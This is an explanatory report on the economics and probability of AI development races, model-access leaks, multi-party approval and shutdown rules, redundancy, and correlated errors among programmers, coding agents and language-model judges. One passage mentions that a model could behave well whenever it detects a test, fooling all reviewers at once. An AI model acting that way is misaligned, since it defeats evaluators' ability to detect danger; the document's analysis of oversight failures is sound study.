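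The third assumption is that safety work slows development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But the result holds only if alignment, the work of making AI do what its designers intend, slows the growth of capability. Where customers prefer reliable products, some safety work pays for itself. This is more likely for work that fixes faults users notice every day than for work that prevents a rare failure nobody has yet seen.

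### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader can work out how careful it can be before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions.

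Their formulas give these risks of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Risk is lowest throughout when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but which of the other two columns is safer varies. When enmity and μ are both low, letting teams see everyone's capability can be safer than letting each see only its own. Adding teams can also lower risk. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

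These results apply to sharing information about capabilities, such as test results for an unreleased model. They do not directly apply to sharing safety techniques. Publishing a technique changes how much speed a team gives up for a given level of safety, which Armstrong and colleagues hold fixed, but it does not reveal who is ahead.

The finding about information also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The race's decisiveness, m, is how much a lead matters. A state that is 0.1 ahead after accounting for its precautions wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and more than 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

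Races are generally safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners on safety then improves a competitor's chances less. Luck also changes the effect of openness about capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. They compare public knowledge of capabilities with private knowledge, where each state knows only its own. With their illustrative values, public knowledge is more dangerous when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that. Risk is never higher when states don't know even their own capability than when they know it privately.

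They suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures, which would favour disclosure early and secrecy late. But they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, so a regulator could not use the model to decide when to switch. Their historical examples illustrate the mechanism rather than test it. In the late 1950s, for instance, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented some of that build-up.

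Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This version probably fits AI better, since several companies test and release powerful models long before anyone could be said to have won.

Another limitation of these models is that each team chooses once and cannot react to its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibrium, the firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at some point to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk,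 either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy does harm when rivals can watch and respond to one another over a long period. A firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies best to rivals who will each make one final dash. In longer contests, outside inspectors who report on unreleased models could make restraint easier to keep up, provided both firms believe the danger is large enough to threaten their own profits.

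### Spending safety on speed

Publishing a safety technique may not make AI systems safer, because developers can use it to increase performance instead. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a model of the safety-performance trade-off, built with Robert Trager. If researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every developer, a developer could keep its performance the same and have a safer system, or accept the old level of risk and build a more powerful one. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful system. Economists call this risk compensation, as when people drive faster because they are wearing seat belts.

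Risk compensation, in which developers use safety improvements to go faster, does not occur among developers already going as fast as they can, so any safety improvement there reduces risk. A small safety advance may therefore do the most good among reckless developers, because careful ones still have room to speed up and may use the advance to do so. In most cases, risk compensation removes only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice.

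*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how a net increase in risk could happen. Two states learn about a technology over time. At each step a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster, both states use it at every stage. Above about 17 per cent, the state that is behind holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. An improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to stop holding back and use the most powerful version at every stage. The change is so abrupt partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from.

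Their practical example is autonomous weapons. Major armies have hesitated to field weapons that operate without human control because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them that the remaining risk was acceptable. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially. The advice is different for bitter enemies who would both use the most dangerous version anyway, because making it safer then reduces the risk.

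They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is behind, hates losing and still has a fair chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is more dangerous, because capability helps a team win but does not make its system safer. Whether it is wise to help a competitor that is behind therefore depends partly on whether the knowledge it receives improves its understanding of the system or only its speed.

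More money, like more knowledge, does not always make a race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, and examines what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. It finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably make the race safer unless those developers care much more about safety than their competitors do.

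Fudenberg and Koh's model is more encouraging about safety research, because faster progress in safety shortens the wait for a firm that pauses and so makes restraint easier to sustain. But even very fast progress does not rule out an equilibrium in which both firms keep racing. Faster progress helps most when the firms already have some way of restraining each other.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

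A leader could share its knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In its model, two states do AI research, which brings steady benefits but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At an unknown time, one of them will reach a far more powerful form of AI.

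Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so its lead stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. Paying the laggard to stay out would not work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee that. Sharing discoveries instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again.

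Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the lead. In one numerical example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three, the leader prefers to share nothing. This narrow range appears when ordinary advances are fairly valuable and the final prize is very large. If ordinary advances are worth little, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race even without a bargain. Stafford and Trager also find that a bargain can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They model only two states and leave open how real states would measure a unit of knowledge. The bargain makes the race safer by ensuring that the leader gets the most powerful AI first.

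Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers sharing without any bargain. He models the period between AI that automates the programming behind machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main example, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to produce that speed. The figures therefore illustrate how the model works and are not evidence that companies will behave this way.

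He separates two reasons companies go too fast. Each wants to arrive before the others, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If every company published its capability findings at once, both reasons would disappear. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would move the whole industry closer to the danger, so each would bear the full risk of its own speed. In the model, the companies then slow to the pace of the common rule.

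This is compatible with Bostrom's argument that open science tightens the race, because the two consider different degrees of sharing. Publishing most methods brings rivals closer together but leaves the final lead to be won, while publishing everything immediately removes the lead. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some results private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. Partial openness may therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or full openness, although he does not calculate that case.

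Gan also applies the model to outside verification. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, such audits can reduce risk by making companies spend more on safety, but they do not slow the race, because companies still gain as much from going faster. Even if a rule made every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A company that slowed down alone would also achieve much less than a common rule, since its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Both results assume that customers do not reward safety. A company that lost sales after a bad audit might slow down without a rule.

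### Implications for sharing and merging

The models support sharing safety knowledge in most cases, but they also give a reason to combine sharing with limits on what developers may deploy. If a regulator caps how powerful a system may be, developers cannot use advances in safety to build more powerful systems instead. Without a cap, sharing large safety improvements is more likely to reduce risk than sharing small ones. However, other researchers may need the small improvements to make the large ones, and the models omit this drawback of withholding them.

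The effect of sharing capabilities depends on whether a developer shares its methods or only discloses what its models can do. Telling a regulator or a rival how capable an unreleased model is can help them keep an agreement. But if there is no agreement, a rival that learns it is close behind may speed up its development. Sharing methods also changes the gap between developers, and formal models differ on whether a smaller gap is safer.

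In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues call merging projects the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Gan's results also support having fewer developers. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same as the number of companies grows, each company races harder. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

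A merger can also change the enmity between the remaining teams. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are therefore as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. If the United States merged its developers and China responded by doing the same, there would be fewer teams, but risk might not fall if enmity between them rose. A partial merger through shared ownership could do better, because it lowers enmity even if every team survives.

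With only one team, the formula gives complete safety whenever μ is at least e. But in this model rivalry is the only reason to skimp on precautions. A single project might still hurry to meet a budget or an election date, or might misjudge the danger with nobody outside to correct it. Success in the models also means only that the winner has a working AI. They leave out any harm the winner then does with its power, which is what Hadshar and Davidson feared most from a single project.

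## Calculating the risk when many parties hold access or a vote

Extra parties can add risk even without the competition described in the racing models, and even when everyone means well, because any one of them may make a mistake that the others cannot undo. Elementary probability shows how quickly that risk grows with the number of parties and how much it depends on the decision rule.

### The unilateralist's curse

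Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country sets the policy for the whole world. When any one of several parties can take an action alone, the group acts too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

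In the model, N parties each estimate the value of an action, and their errors are independent. A party acts if its estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that one party mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. All N parties avoid the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 16 per cent chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent with four parties, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, moves further above it.

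Publishing a model's weights has this structure if several developers hold equivalent models, because one release makes such a model public whatever the others decide. A single holder still has a 16 per cent chance of error in the example, and Seger and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as a case of one company doing enormous damage through poor decisions.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can share their evidence before anyone acts, although describing a danger may itself spread it. If they cannot talk, each can discount its own estimate of the action's value, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, because the winner is probably the person who most overestimated the prize. To do this, each party asks what it would believe if all the others had decided against acting. In one version of the model, a party on its own should act on any estimate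 above 0, each of two parties should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four should wait for an estimate of 1.

The parties can also defer to a law or a vote while continuing to disagree. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on guidelines. In the five-party example above, a majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58 to about 3 per cent. It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. A vote among frontier developers would have that bias and would also leave out most of the people the decision affects.

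Deference can suppress good actions too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had generally deferred, but they say that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist’s curse pushed them in the right direction. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the concession is decisive, because loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, and the harms are already widely understood in the areas that most need caution, such as weapons.

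One reader of the post objected that the model assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. If most people who stay silent are protecting themselves, their silence is no evidence that speaking would do harm. This seriously limits the case for deference inside an AI company, where an employee who finds a hidden loyalty in a model may have colleagues with strong reasons not to report it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often already deal with the curse. For example, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug candidate because later testing is meant to find its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

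### The chance of a leak

The same formula applies to leaks, since one careless or disloyal holder is enough. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of leaking a model within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 1 per cent, that chance is about 39 per cent for 50 holders and 87 per cent for 200. Access to Mythos Preview leaked in 2026, but one incident is not enough to estimate p.

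Precautions change the result a great deal, as these equally illustrative cases show:

| Arrangement | 50 holders | 200 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year | 39% | 87% |
| Vetting cuts each holder's chance to 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| Access lasts three months instead of a year | 12% | 39% |
| Monitoring stops four leaks in five before they do harm | 10% | 33% |

Vetting has to cover every holder. If 49 holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking and the fiftieth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if all 50 had a 0.1 per cent chance. Removing that one holder would reduce the risk more than removing 40 of the others.

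Revocable access also limits the damage from a leak, since a developer can cancel a stolen password to a hosted model. Monitoring has a further benefit that the formula leaves out. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the formula naive for estimating the risk that one of many AI systems causes a catastrophe, because developers who notice a failed attempt will tighten their controls before the next one. Similarly, a developer that catches one recipient passing on access can tighten controls on all the others. The formula is therefore most accurate for leaks that nobody notices.

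The risk depends on the harm a leak would do as well as its probability, and that harm depends on how soon attackers would have obtained the capability anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models attackers who can steal a model, copy its behaviour or wait for a competitor's release, and adds together the rates for each route. In his baseline, well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 12.6 months. Commey leaves out leaks from selected recipients, but his method can include them. If every leak reached a capable attacker, fifty recipients who each leak at a rate of 1 per cent a year would raise the total to 1.45 and shorten the average wait to 8.3 months.

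Giving defenders a model early is useful only if they put protections in place before attackers get the capability and before the public release. Let defenders deploy protections at a rate μ, let attackers acquire the capability at a rate λ, and let the public release come after time τ. On Commey's assumptions, the chance of a useful head start is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take six months on average and the release comes after a year, each defender has a 64 per cent chance of protecting itself in time without leaks from recipients, and a 56 per cent chance with fifty recipients that might leak. The 39 per cent chance of a leak therefore lowers each defender's chance by 8 percentage points, but fifty organisations get that chance instead of a handful. The result would be much worse for a capability that attackers could not get any other way.

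Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain that defenders need a head start because they must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it. Giving both sides the same AI model leaves that disadvantage in place. In the paper's model, defenders benefit only from being ahead of attackers, not from both sides becoming more capable, so a leak to an attacker removes most of the value of early access. The capability estimates come from a panel of language models, so the mechanism is more convincing than any particular length of head start.

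### Approving and stopping

Sharing authority differs from sharing access because a rule can require several parties to agree. Suppose three parties review each proposed release. Each wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for approval | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
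| Any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The first and last rows are opposite cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides when any party can block an action. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

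The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If half the proposed models are dangerous, requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only when releasing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. If one model in ten is dangerous, it must be more than 81 times as bad. A reviewer who fears a catastrophe will think the harm easily exceeds either threshold. For an ordinary model whose faults the developer can repair, requiring unanimity mostly delays useful products.

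Stopping a system reverses the arithmetic. If all three parties must agree before a dangerous model goes offline, it stays in use 27.1 per cent of the time, because at least one of them fails to see the danger. If any one of them can stop it, that falls to 0.1 per cent. There is therefore a good case for requiring several approvals to release a model but only one objection to stop it. MacAskill's proposed international project works roughly this way, since deploying a model would need a large majority but each founding country would hold shutdown switches. Treaties often have a similar asymmetry for a different reason. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) observes that they need every party's signature to begin but usually let any party withdraw, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does, because no outside power can force a state to stay.

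Letting any party stop a model also has drawbacks. At least one of the three parties would halt a safe model in 27.1 per cent of reviews, and with four independent reviews a year, the chance of at least one needless halt rises to 72 per cent. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026, defenders lost access to them along with everyone else. One compromise would let any party impose a short pause but require a majority to extend it. The pause would have to be long enough for the others to examine the evidence, but too short for a party to use it to disable a rival or pressure the developer.

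### When the parties fail together

These results assume independent errors, but reviewers of AI models may make the same mistakes because they all rely on the developer's test results, use the same testing software or face a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The calculated risk depends heavily on whether real teams make independent errors, which needs to be tested by experiment.

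Suppose that in 5 per cent of cases some shared cause misleads all three parties into approving a dangerous model. Each party's total error stays at 10 per cent, so in the remaining 95 per cent of cases it errs with probability (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance of a wrong approval becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 5.8%.

That is twice the earlier figure of 2.8 per cent, although no individual reviewer has become worse. Under the unanimity rule, wrong approvals rise far more sharply, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Adding reviewers barely helps, since a majority of five still approves a dangerous model 5.1 per cent of the time. Replacing one reviewer with another who uses different data and methods could help more than adding ten with the same weakness.

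Where one mistake is enough to cause harm, shared causes of error make harm less likely rather than more. If any one of the three reviewers can approve a release, shared causes reduce wrong approvals from 27.1 to 19.2 per cent, because the reviewers more often make errors on the same cases. Likewise, fifty recipients who use the same insecure software may be less likely to suffer at least one leak than fifty with unrelated weaknesses, but a leak may affect all fifty at once.

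### Sagan's problem with redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Redundancy means having spare components in case others fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument, including an example about aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. If each engine had a 10 per cent chance of failing, far more than any real one, a plane that needs only one working engine would crash 10 per cent of the time with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three.

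An added guard may help the attackers, just as an added engine may catch fire. At *Insider Threats*, a 2017 panel at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Sagan described the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. Her security service had responded to threats by adding guards. One of them was a cousin of her trusted guard Beant Singh, and the two arranged to serve together and shot her. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan wrote with the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure covers only thefts, so it can't be used to estimate how often a trusted guard steals, which the leak formula requires.

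Sagan's second concern is that people make less effort when they expect others to do the work. Several outside evaluators could each assume that another has run the hardest test. His third is that backups encourage risk-taking. In 1986, managers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets wanted to postpone its launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. A developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model sooner because five outside groups have examined it.

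Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but showed how much Sagan's numbers depend on his assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so two guards work best and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every extra guard. The force's overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there.

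Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can require two people for any critical task, so that a traitor cannot act alone. But he warned that a site hiring in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully. A developer that expands an access programme quickly faces the same danger, so its p may rise along with n.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had exaggerated the drawbacks of redundancy. He distinguished between failures that spread from one component to the next and failures that an outside cause inflicts on several at once. Barriers between components can stop the first kind, but only components with different weaknesses help against the second. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's concerns. Disloyal insiders made the system less secure as it grew, and shirking made that worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security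 by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, which helps explain the result. A developer that expanded its monitoring along with its list of recipients could avoid much of the problem.

None of these papers measured how strong the effects are at real sites. Sagan said in 2017 that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

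### The quantities to estimate

To decide who gets access, a developer would need to know how likely each kind of recipient is to leak over a stated period, what share of leaks monitoring would catch, and how much harm attackers could do before losing access. It would also need to know how soon attackers could get a similar capability elsewhere, and how many defenders would use the model and how quickly. Commey adds that safeguards need separate measurements of the misuse they deter and the legitimate work they obstruct.

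Deciding how to distribute authority requires knowing how often each reviewer misjudges dangerous models and safe ones, what share of proposed models are dangerous, how the harms of the two mistakes compare, and how often reviewers make the same mistake. Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to learn how guard forces of different sizes perform. Developers could similarly plant known faults in a model and record which evaluators find them, to measure both individual and shared errors. But the test would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant. Experience with real releases accumulates slowly, and it can miss shared errors for some time. If a shared cause misleads a panel in 5 per cent of its decisions, the panel still has a 36 per cent chance of making its first twenty decisions without a shared error.

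## Experiments on independent teams and simulated races

Separate teams can catch one another's mistakes only if they do not all make the same ones. Whole AI companies are hard to experiment on, but researchers have studied smaller versions of the problem with programmers and with language models. Others have asked people to play rival developers and governments in simulated races.

### Programs written separately

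In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Estimates of how well this would work assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

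Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 true-or-false results along the way. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a version and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove faults the versions shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

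Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written far apart also failed together. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

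Some students misunderstood the problem in the same way. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Other programs had faults in unrelated parts of the code but still failed together, because certain inputs were difficult in several ways. Working separately does little to prevent this second kind of shared failure, because those inputs are hard for everyone.

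The programs could still have caught many of one another's mistakes. By Knight and Leveson's counts, about four in five failures occurred on inputs that the other 26 programs got right, although a single bad program accounted for half of all failures. A majority vote among three programs was much more reliable than one program, failing on about 40 inputs in a million on average compared with about 700. The usual calculation, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted about one failure in a million and so greatly exaggerated the improvement.

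Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped devise N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment as a small classroom exercise with too little testing. They argued that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

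In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail on the same inputs, and that nobody had tested for such shared failures in the six-program experiment. That experiment's 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA-led experiment at four universities, in which one of the critics took part. Its 20 programs did not fail independently either, which supported Knight and Leveson.

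The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson agreed that someone should investigate this, and they claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied. But they doubted that more testing of the programs would be enough. In another experiment, with eight programs, Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind simultaneous failures, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Outside evaluators of AI models could likewise overlook the same cases as the developers.

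Very rare failures are even harder to study. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. People would want safeguards against an AI catastrophe to meet the same standard of reliability.

Because the students had the same task and did not communicate, the experiment isolates the effect of working separately. It is weaker evidence about organisations. A company may release a dangerous model because of a deadline or a manager who ignored a warning, and the students faced nothing similar. Companies also hire one another's staff and read the same research, which could make their mistakes more alike, while internal reviews and different procedures could make them less so. The students also never examined one another's programs,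 as an outside evaluator would. Someone looking for faults in another person's work may find more of them than someone attempting the same task.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test programs on their own. It used the 1986 specification, 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 opening tests. The table compares the two experiments, each of which used a million inputs. The last row is calculated from the same data.

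| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

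Voting helped the coding agents much less than it had helped the students. Even the gain in the table is inflated, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the agents' failures. Without that program, the average would be about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a vote among three. Voting protected against the occasional bad program but did little about the fault that many programs shared, drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

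Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the tool often did not change which inputs caused failures. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparing a faulty program from another tool with one of them would have exposed the fault. The experiment covered a single task, and the models had probably learned from much of the same text and code.

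Two earlier papers cover far more models, but on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.

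After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they are independent, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most that could remain:

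(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. In the 90 per cent example, ignoring the small chance of picking the same wrong answer, an observed agreement of 90.5 per cent would score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each possible answer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups scored higher. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

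Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem. Both papers' estimates of chance agreement treat every wrong answer as equally likely to be chosen, although a well-written question usually has one that would attract people too. If the answer key is wrong, good models that all answer correctly will also appear to make the same mistake. Neither explanation applies to the coding experiment, where the programs had to produce their own solutions.

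Greater similarity between models also does not always mean more shared mistakes in total. If two weak models each miss 40 per cent of faults independently, 16 per cent will get past both. If two strong models each miss the same 10 per cent, only that 10 per cent will get past both, so the strong pair is safer even though the second model catches no faults that the first misses.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and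 on some of these they all gave the same wrong answer.

### One developer's model checking another's

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other models, since people cannot read it all. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

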